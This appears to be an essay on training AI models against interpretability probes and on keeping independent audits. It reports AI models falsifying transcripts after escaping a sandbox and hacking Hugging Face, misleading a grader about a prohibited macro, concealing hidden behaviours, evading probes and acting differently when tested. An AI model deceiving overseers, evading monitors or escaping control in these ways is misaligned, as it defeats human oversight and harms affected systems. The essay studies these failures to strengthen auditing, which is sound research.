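In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied all three probes after training models on a readout. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes anything toxic. The model responded to toxic comments from a public dataset, and a text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 labelled responses, using layer-20 activations averaged over the tokens of each response.

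In the DPO experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response with the lowest probe score was used as the chosen response in a pair, and the one with the highest score as the rejected response. Another version averaged the scores of ten probes. In the baseline, the text classifier picked the pairs.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the model trained on 10,000 toxic comments, as it might on unfiltered social media text. The loss was L_LM + λp with λ = 1, so the full gradient passed through a frozen probe. With ten probes, the penalty used them one after another.

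| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

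The last three columns give AUROC. Before training, the model wrote toxic responses to 22–23% of comments. All three DPO versions reduced toxicity, but those that used probes reduced it somewhat less. The probe versions fit the first row of the diagnostic table because the behaviour became rarer and all the probes still worked.

Surprisingly, the baseline made toxicity harder to detect, even for retrained probes, although it was trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. But the optimiser never receives the probe's score, so any such effect must come from which responses the probe picked. Pairs that differ strongly along the probe's direction might lead the model to keep using that direction, but nobody has tested this.

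The difference could also come from the labels. The classifier that picked the baseline's pairs also measured toxicity in the trained models and supplied the labels for every AUROC. The baseline model may have learned to write toxic text that this classifier misses. The labels would then be less accurate for that model, which would lower every probe's AUROC and make the 11% look better than it is. Relabelling the responses with an independent grader would show how much of the difference remains.

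Each model had only one training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three responses. The gap between retrained probes (0.770 compared with 0.926 and 0.992) is harder to dismiss, but it also needs to be replicated.

The results were different for fine-tuning, where the penalty hardly reduced toxicity. This is unsurprising when every training example is toxic. Wehner and Fritz tried strengths from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, and the toxicity rate varied between 32% and 42% without a steady trend. With one probe in the penalty, that probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without the penalty, and the held-out probes' AUROC was 0.010 lower. Retrained probes scored 0.973. This looks like very mild evasion, which is how Wehner and Fritz interpret it. However, the training and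 held-out probes already differed by 0.017 in the model without a penalty, so the effect is not much larger than the ordinary difference between probes.

They also think the penalty mainly lowered all the scores without changing their order. If so, a developer could restore much of the accuracy by choosing a new threshold.

Toxicity is an easy case for all of these probes because it's visible in the words. A probe that averages over the response reads activations that the model computed from those words, so an insult will almost always leave some trace in the activations. A lie, however, can look exactly like a true statement. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a proof of concept and expect training on probes to be more valuable for deception, where a text classifier is less useful. Their experiment can't show whether retrained probes would recover deception as easily.

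### Reward probes on the trained model

In RLFR, the probes that supplied the rewards read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes worked on the trained model's own activations. The trained model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes picked the best one, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, though the test used a single seed. A developer can therefore run the finished system without keeping the original model in memory.

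This shows that the probes still ranked the responses well. It wouldn't reveal a shift that raised or lowered all the scores together, because picking the best of 32 responses depends only on the order of their scores.

The monitoring probes, which find claims and predict whether they are false, also ran on the trained model's activations in the final evaluation. At a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision), and they flagged 56% of all false claims (recall). At these rates, in an answer with 9.6 false claims, the probes would catch about 5.4, miss 4.2 and wrongly flag about one true claim. With corrections kept out of the text, precision was 88% and recall 61%.

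Training never rewarded the model for changing the monitoring probes' scores, so these probes most resemble the held-out probes in the three-probe test. Their results can't show how well a probe works when training optimises against it. They also don't show whether recall fell during training, because the original and final models were tested differently. The probe's AUROC of 0.94 comes from claims that Gemini had already located in the original model's answers, whereas in the final evaluation another probe had to find the claims first. Repeating the final measurement on the original model would show whether recall changed.

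Reinforcement learning may also disturb activations less than other kinds of training. Tsatsos found cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between the activations of his base models and those of their reinforcement-learning versions. He left those versions out of his study because they had changed too little to test a probe.

### Refitting the probe during training

A frozen probe goes out of date as the model changes, so a developer may want to refit it every few steps. In the two-dimensional example, training moved one coordinate while the behaviour continued to depend on the other. A refitted probe would pick up the remaining coordinate, and the penalty would then apply to that too. Refitting keeps the training signal accurate, but as it continues, training can lower the loss in only two ways. The model can stop the behaviour, or it can represent the concept in a form that no probe of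 that kind can read. In the second case, an auditor can't recover the concept by fitting another probe of the same kind.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tests which of these happens. For harmfulness, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose refusals had been removed and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with no built-in moderation. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. At each step, the model writes answers, and every token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's raw score and positive values mean harmful or dishonest. A score of 0.5 adds 1.5, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. A KL term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original's.

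The researchers compared keeping the probe frozen, updating it from its current weights after each step, and refitting it from scratch after each step. In the harmfulness experiments, each update used the same 1,500 labelled answers, with new activations from the model as it changed.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had fallen below the threshold together, although the two groups were still easy to separate. Refitting the probes lowered harmfulness substantially and reduced general ability by at most 5%. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

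The concepts also remained readable after training with updated probes. New linear probes fitted afterwards detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 in the original models, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. Refitting from scratch gave similar results for harmfulness, at 0.84–0.90.

This is good evidence that refitting doesn't necessarily destroy a concept's readability, though the test was easier than a real audit. The AUROC values come from the best layer, and with refitting from scratch some later layers became harder to read. The main figures also come from stored answers that the trained model didn't write, so they show that the model still represents harmfulness in text it reads, whereas an auditor needs to detect it in what the model writes. Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and BLOCK-EM's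 penalty lost much of its initial effect when training continued.

The models often replaced harmful compliance with behaviour a developer would not want. They almost never refused outright. Instead, they reinterpreted a dangerous request as one about cooking, gave instructions with no usable content, or produced broken text, which was especially common in Mistral. The penalty specifies which activations to avoid but not what a good answer looks like, so the harmfulness score alone overstates the improvement. The honesty experiment had no such problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

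If a developer has decided to put a probe in the loss, the Zurich and Tübingen results support refitting the probe during training rather than freezing it. But models in other studies have evaded their monitors, and it is still unknown how long the concept stays readable under more training pressure.

### Training a model to stay readable

In July 2026, Dingeto proposed reversing the objective, so that training rewards a model for keeping chosen information readable. The proposal grew out of a problem with a newer interpretability tool that uses two networks. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A good reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is faithful. Dingeto tested a public version of the tool built for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing specific claims in the descriptions one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes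 noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test misses some of them, but it suggests that the reconstruction score mostly reflects the description's general topic.

One remedy is to train the model so that its activations stay close to their reconstructions. When Dingeto tried this, new probes also lost accuracy, so the information had disappeared, not just drifted. The model still predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary test of language ability would not have revealed the loss. This case is the last row of the diagnostic table.

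Dingeto's own method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, called heads, that read a chosen layer while the model trains:

L = L_LM + w·L_heads(h, y).

Here y is a set of facts the developer can compute from the text, such as which of 64 words occurred recently, and w sets the strength of the added term. This has the same form as a probe penalty, but the added term shrinks when the information becomes *easier* to read. The heads and the model train together and could come to rely on each other, so Dingeto measures readability only with new probes.

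On Pythia-160M, new probes read the chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 when there were 8 or 64 words, compared with 0.77–0.80 in a model trained without heads. With 64 words and the best settings, next-token loss rose by 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from no increase and lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1%. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14–0.20, which lowers that probability by 13–18%.

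In an early version with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes could read nothing extra. Giving present and absent words equal weight solved this.

Readability also declines if training continues without the heads. When Dingeto did this, the AUROC for one group of chosen words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 by step 2,000, close to the 0.770 of a model that had never had heads. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept it at 0.849. A developer who used RECAP early on would have to keep using it through every later stage of training to preserve readability.

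Probes on the RECAP model did better than probes on the control only for words that the heads had covered. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the developer has to know in advance what an auditor will need to read and have reliable labels for it. It is easy to compute whether a word appeared recently, but there is no comparable source of labels for whether a model intends to deceive someone.

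### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe can read information perfectly from a model, that information may not affect what the model does. Dingeto tested this by replacing the activations that held the chosen content, which changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. A probe could find the content there, but the model seemed to make almost no use of it. A model trained to keep a readable record of a concept could in principle base its behaviour on a different representation.

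Models trained in the usual way show a similar gap. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 in d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread. For example, a fall from 0 to −0.34 would lower AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.4.

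On another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to an otherwise unchanged fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Probes that read the tokens of the texts changed little.

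An auditor relying on those probes would have found them about as accurate as before and missed the reversal in the model's answers. Laubrock traced the change in the authorship answers by swapping activations between checkpoints in the two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the activations at the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and computes its answer.

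## Keeping an independent check for audits

Nobody can yet predict reliably whether a readout will still work after a developer has trained on it. A cautious developer can avoid the problem by keeping interpretability out of training and using it only to examine the finished model. Supporters call this using interpretability as a test set, after the data that machine learning developers hold back to measure how a model does on examples it hasn't seen. A developer who does this gives up a training signal that might have produced a better model.

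### What a clean reading is worth

A clean reading is evidence of a good model only if a bad model would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose that 10% of training runs yield a bad model, and that an audit catches 80% of bad models and never flags a good one. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 produce good models, which all pass. Of the 100 bad models, 80 fail and 20 pass. So 20 of the 920 models that pass are bad, or about 2.2%.

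Now suppose the developer trains on the same readout, and afterwards it flags none of the models. Every model passes the audit, so the share of bad models among those that pass is the same as the share among all the models trained. Training on the readout does better than reserving it for audits only if it cuts that share from 10% to below 2.2%.

If a fraction p of models are bad and the audit catches a fraction c of those, the share of passing models that are bad is p(1 − c)/(1 − pc). The table keeps p at 10% and varies c.

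| Bad models the audit catches | Bad models among those that pass | Bad runs per 100 that training must prevent to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | more than 78 |
| 50% | 5.3% | more than 47 |
| 20% | 8.2% | more than 18 |

A developer therefore has a strong reason to reserve a readout for audits only if the audit that uses it works well. If the audit catches only one in five bad models, the developer loses little by using the readout for training.

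Real training will rarely ruin an audit completely. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, handles the cases in between with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of good after passing = odds of good before × P(pass | good)/P(pass | bad).

In the example, the odds that a model is good start at 9 to 1, and passing the check multiplies them by 1/0.2 = 5, giving 45 to 1. If training on the readout halves the share of bad runs to 5% but lowers the catch rate to 60%, the odds after passing become 19 × 1/0.4 = 47.5 to 1, slightly better than before. If the catch rate falls to 50%, they become 38 to 1, which is worse. This supports the essay's conclusion that neither policy is always better.

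The essay also gives a reason why training on a test might improve the models themselves. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake the test, so training on it then could push the model towards good values that persist. By the end of training, a capable model might pass whatever its values, which would make a test saved until then worthless. The essay presents this as a possibility and reports no experiment.

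### Discarding a model instead of correcting it

A developer who audits finished models and discards those that fail is also selecting for clean readings. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the essay that prompted the one above, argues that this doesn't do the same damage to the audit, even slowly. In its example, a developer has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails would pass after a tiny change to its weights.

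If the developer adds a penalty for failing, gradient descent will probably find the tiny change, and a model that passes will be aligned only 10% of the time. If the developer instead trains without the penalty, discards any model that fails and tries another method from the list, a passing model is aligned half the time, because 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass out of 1,000 methods. The essay compares this second approach to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence, since the first to succeed probably speaks French. Adding the penalty is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation, which would attract people who look it up.

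The two approaches apply very different amounts of selection. A developer who audits three finished models gets three pass-or-fail verdicts, which can distinguish at most eight outcomes and come too late to change those models. In RLFR, which trained a model to correct its false claims, the reward probes would have supplied nearly 12 million scores, assuming 32,768 responses at each of 360 steps. A probe in the loss influences training even more, because it also supplies a gradient.

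This depends on the runs being independent, and a commenter under the essay doubts that they would be. Suppose the audit still catches 80% of bad models, but the developer has only one method, with a 10% chance that it *always* produces bad models. If the method is bad and the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, a bad model will eventually pass. The overall risk is back at 10%, and the audit has only caused delay. A developer who changes the method after the first failure does much better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends roughly this approach, using good tests on disposable runs to learn which methods to abandon.

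Discarding models also costs money. In the essay's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average. At $10 billion a run, the hypothetical figure in *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, that is $56 billion. A company that can afford only one run may well release a model that failed. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives another reason to expect this, which is that evidence from a model's internals may not persuade people to take expensive action. If the developer in the first example released half of the models that failed, 60 of 960 released models would be bad, or 6.3%. The test-set argument therefore holds only if the tool detects bad models and someone acts on the results.

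### How audits use internals now

The most developed published example comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that the company used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE with text in the middle instead of a list of feature values. It consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under audit:

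1. The verbaliser receives one activation h, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs an activation ĥ.
3. Training compares the two. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The verbaliser initially produced nonsense, so the researchers fine-tuned both networks on another Claude model's summaries of text before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning brought explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The objective doesn't require explanations to be true, so their value to an auditor has to be tested.

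During the audit, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the user's prompt. These explanations led the investigators to suspect faulty training data. They searched for it and confirmed their suspicion when they found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers remained in the original language.

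In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate attribution analysis supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. The model used a macro that its instructions prohibited, then added a variable declaring that it had used none. The explanations described an attempt to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

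A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which undermines ordinary tests. NLAs also help with this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the NLA explanation of any of them referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards or away from test-awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

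The researchers acknowledge that the percentages mean little. Each transcript has 50 explanations, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

A bigger weakness is that explanations often contain false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Auditors at Anthropic therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. These checks cover only claims that can be compared with the text, not claims about what the model believed, which nobody can check directly.

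### Tests on models with known faults

Researchers can measure an audit's catch rate only on models whose faults they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models. Its training included invented documents describing 52 such errors, for example a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and it learned to act on 47 of them and conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model. With an NLA, the agent could identify the root cause without access to the training data. SAE features pointed to individual habits, such as the preference for chocolate, but missed the motive connecting them. An NLA just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, but one two-thirds of the way through didn't.

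Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a broader benchmark, *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations showing it, then trained the models not to confess. This second stage used either examples of not confessing or a stronger method that also penalises confessions. An investigating agent got ten guesses at the behaviour.

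| Tools given to the agent | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus automated prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus automated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or edit activations helped most on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

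In one case, SAE features from a model that cheats on coding tests pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence and kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a better investigator might get more from the same features.

With these rates, the earlier formula gives a rough idea of what developers would be protecting. If 10% of runs produce bad models, an audit that catches 51.3% of them leaves 5.1% bad models among those that pass, and one that catches 22.2% leaves 8.0%. These figures are optimistic because they leave out false alarms on good models, which the benchmark couldn't measure since every model in it had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses.

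### What developers say about their own tools

By late 2026 developers were relying on model internals more than these results might suggest, mainly to monitor models in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews activity, then agents that investigate, and finally people. The document also discusses, as a separate topic, how to monitor models without giving them an incentive to evade monitoring.

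Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several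 properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

If text becomes less informative, it becomes more valuable to have a check on internals and to keep it working, but auditors have to be able to use it. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators couldn't read the model's internals,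 so it made no difference to their investigation whether anyone had trained on them.

### Training with one tool and testing with another

In Goodfire's February 2026 essay on intentional design, Tom McGrath proposed a compromise in which developers train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. SAEs and similar decompositions suit training, where a tool has to run constantly and so must use little computation. For a final audit, where a tool runs once and can use far more computation, he suggests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

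An NLA also fits the second role. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it takes too much compute to run on every token during a large reinforcement learning run. This gives only partial protection, because a developer could have the NLA label a few thousand activations, fit a small probe to those labels and train on the probe.

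Whether the compromise works depends on how the two tools fail. Suppose that 100 of the usual 1,000 runs produce bad models, and that an SAE audit and an NLA audit would each catch 80% of them. Suppose also that training on the SAE turns 50 of the bad models into good ones and makes the SAE audit miss the other 50.

| How the developer uses the tools | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models |
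|---|---|---|
| NLA as an audit, SAE unused | 20 | 2.2% |
| Both as audits, with independent misses | 4 | 0.4% |
| SAE in training, NLA audit still catches 80% | 10 | 1.0% |
| SAE in training, NLA audit now catches 40% | 30 | 3.1% |

If the NLA is unaffected, the split beats a single audit. It still does worse than keeping both tools for the audit, because the developer has used one of two independent checks for training. To beat two audits, training would again have to prevent about 78 of the 100 bad runs. If training on the SAE also lowers the NLA's catch rate, the split can do worse than not using the SAE at all. In this example, that happens when the catch rate falls below about 58%.

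If the NLA and the SAE always missed the same models, auditing with both would find nothing that auditing with one didn't, so the developer would lose little by training on the SAE. But then a change that hid a fault from the SAE would probably hide it from the NLA too.

One reason two tools could fail together is that they share an assumption. McGrath notes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far all make the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training moves a concept into a form that breaks this assumption, all of them may miss it. He therefore has more hope for flexible tools such as activation oracles, which could in principle read forms that a linear tool can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLAs may miss things that simpler tools detect, because a model may hold information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.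 A probe and an NLA should therefore fail in somewhat different cases. In the same study, rewording a question changed activation oracles' scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident false answers.

Two tools can also share a source of error outside the model, such as a language model that labels data for both, much as Gemini did for RLFR's probes and final evaluation. Two tools that read only the same layer will both miss a concept that appears only in other layers, as the choice of layer in the Haiku experiment shows. An NLA starts as a copy of the audited model, so training that changes the model also changes the tool's starting point.

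Agreement between tools is only weak evidence that they would fail independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features mostly supported the claims in NLA explanations. This is a reason to trust both tools on an ordinary model, but it also suggests that they draw on much the same information. AuditBench provides indirect evidence that tools can fail together. Its training penalised only what the models said, not their activations, yet the tools that read or edit activations still lost their advantage on the models with the stronger training.

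A direct test would train models with known hidden behaviours against one tool, then measure how much the behaviours decline and how much worse every other tool becomes at finding what remains. It would also need control models trained for as long without the tool, to show how much worse the other tools would have become through further training alone. The measured catch rates would replace the invented ones in the table.

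### What an auditor has to be told

An auditor can't tell from a clean reading whether training produced it. The developer has to disclose at least the following:

- **The readouts.** For each one used in training, the auditor needs the concept, the layer, the examples and labels behind it, and the weights. An audit tool that shares the labels isn't independent even if its method is different.
- **The route and the amount.** Filtering data once with a probe and putting the probe in the loss for thousands of steps have very different implications, and so does refitting the probe along the way.
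- **Selection between models.** The auditor needs to know whether the developer used a readout to choose among several trained versions, how many models failed earlier audits, and what the developer changed after each failure.
- **Earlier checkpoints.** A copy from before the readout entered training, and a control run if one exists, let the auditor measure how much the reading has changed.

This list includes indirect uses. A team that trains on answers graded by an NLA has used the NLA in training, even if nobody added an activation score to the loss. Developers may also not know about every use, because in a large company a data filter that one team built from a probe can enter a training run without the audit team knowing.

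### The dispute over Goodfire

The compromise drew attention because it came from Goodfire, which published its essay on 5 February 2026, the same day it announced a new round of investment. Within a day, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asked whether choosing among the components of a gradient really differed from penalising bad thoughts until a model hides them. One commenter replied that it would differ only if the developer understood every component, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands.

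McGrath concedes part of this and calls the conflict with using interpretability as a test a real tension. He argues that simple safeguards, such as running the reward probe on a frozen copy, have held up through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that judging methods early can rule out solutions before anyone tries them. He also says developers would need to test any such method extensively before using it on a frontier model. A frozen copy protects the reward, but the test-set argument concerns the finished model's own activations, which RLFR never rewarded the model for changing.

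Neel Nanda joined the argument two days later with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that nobody knows how much damage training on internals does and that research is the way to find out, though he doesn't claim that frontier developers should train this way. He also doubts that there is yet much of an interpretability test to protect, since he trusts no existing lie detector and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's audits as experimental. He expects the damage to depend on what the training is for. Using internals to train a model to write tidier code would probably harm an audit less than using them to train it not to deceive.

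His doubt about the test was fair in February, but it is weaker now because the published NLA results, OpenAI's probes and Anthropic's production monitors give developers more to lose. AuditBench, from the same month as his essay, still supports his view that such tools need a lot of improvement.

A commenter on Nanda's essay gave the best reply to his claim that internals are not special. The commenter argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning behind it, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has no deeper level left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear ones or activation oracles may still work. The disagreement then depends on whether the tools fail together, which an experiment could settle.

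The commenter also argues that developers adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it makes models hide their reasoning, when they should first have to show that it doesn't. The commenter cites as precedents Anthropic, which originally trained on written reasoning, and OpenAI, which had to publish a whole paper to establish the danger. Nanda replies that outsiders could easily run the necessary experiments on internals. He adds that critics would have to show not only that a tool was damaged but also that it was important. That leaves most of the work to the critics, which is what the commenter objects to. It is also unclear how outsiders could run the experiment on a frontier model, since they rarely have full access to one.

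Commercial incentives added to these concerns. One critic believed that Goodfire planned to sell frontier developers a way to train on model internals, and couldn't see how else investors expected to make more than $1.2 billion in profits. Nanda thought this would be a poor business plan because there are only about five possible customers, each could do the work itself, and he doubted that any would pay more than $25 million. From talking to the company, he was fairly sure that it wasn't the main plan. The critic was relieved but preferred to wait and see who the customers were.

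Goodfire has since presented probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). A developer would be tempted to train on such probes.

Nanda also argued that developers would not train on internals soon because their training systems are hard to modify. Other commenters disagreed, and one estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Nanda partly conceded, calling that version only fairly annoying to implement. The difficulty is therefore least likely to deter developers from using a probe to supply a reward, which is also the most disputed way to train on internals.

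Steven Byrnes's position offers Goodfire little support. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he would accept the straightforward version for language models only if interpretability became thorough enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He makes an exception for brain-like designs, where reward never directly updates the beliefs that the readout inspects. He models this exception on human compassion, which responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, although wanting the friend to be well doesn't directly change that belief.

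One reply suggested building something similar with gradient routing, so that rewards from a readout would change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights. One commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* expects the right theory to come from work on the overall design of AI systems, and to look quite different from Goodfire's work. A frozen copy meets Byrnes's condition in a narrow sense, since the reward can't alter the network the probe reads. But the probe is then reading a different model's beliefs, which loses the feature that made his example attractive.

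Other participants think the harm depends on how deep the features are, meaning how much of the model's useful reasoning relies on them. This extends Nanda's point about the easiest path, because changing how a model represents a deeper concept would reduce its performance more. On this view, a penalty on a shallow SAE feature will fail to remove a behaviour that helps the model reach many goals, such as avoiding shutdown, while a readout of something the model can't reason without might still work after training.

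This is more useful than a blanket rule because it identifies what a developer would have to measure. Proponents of this view also say that developers who train on probes can almost never convincingly explain why their features would be the harder thing to change. A developer could get some evidence by training a copy of the model to hide the concept, without penalising the behaviour, and measuring how much performance the copy loses. A small loss would be a good reason to reserve that readout for the audit.
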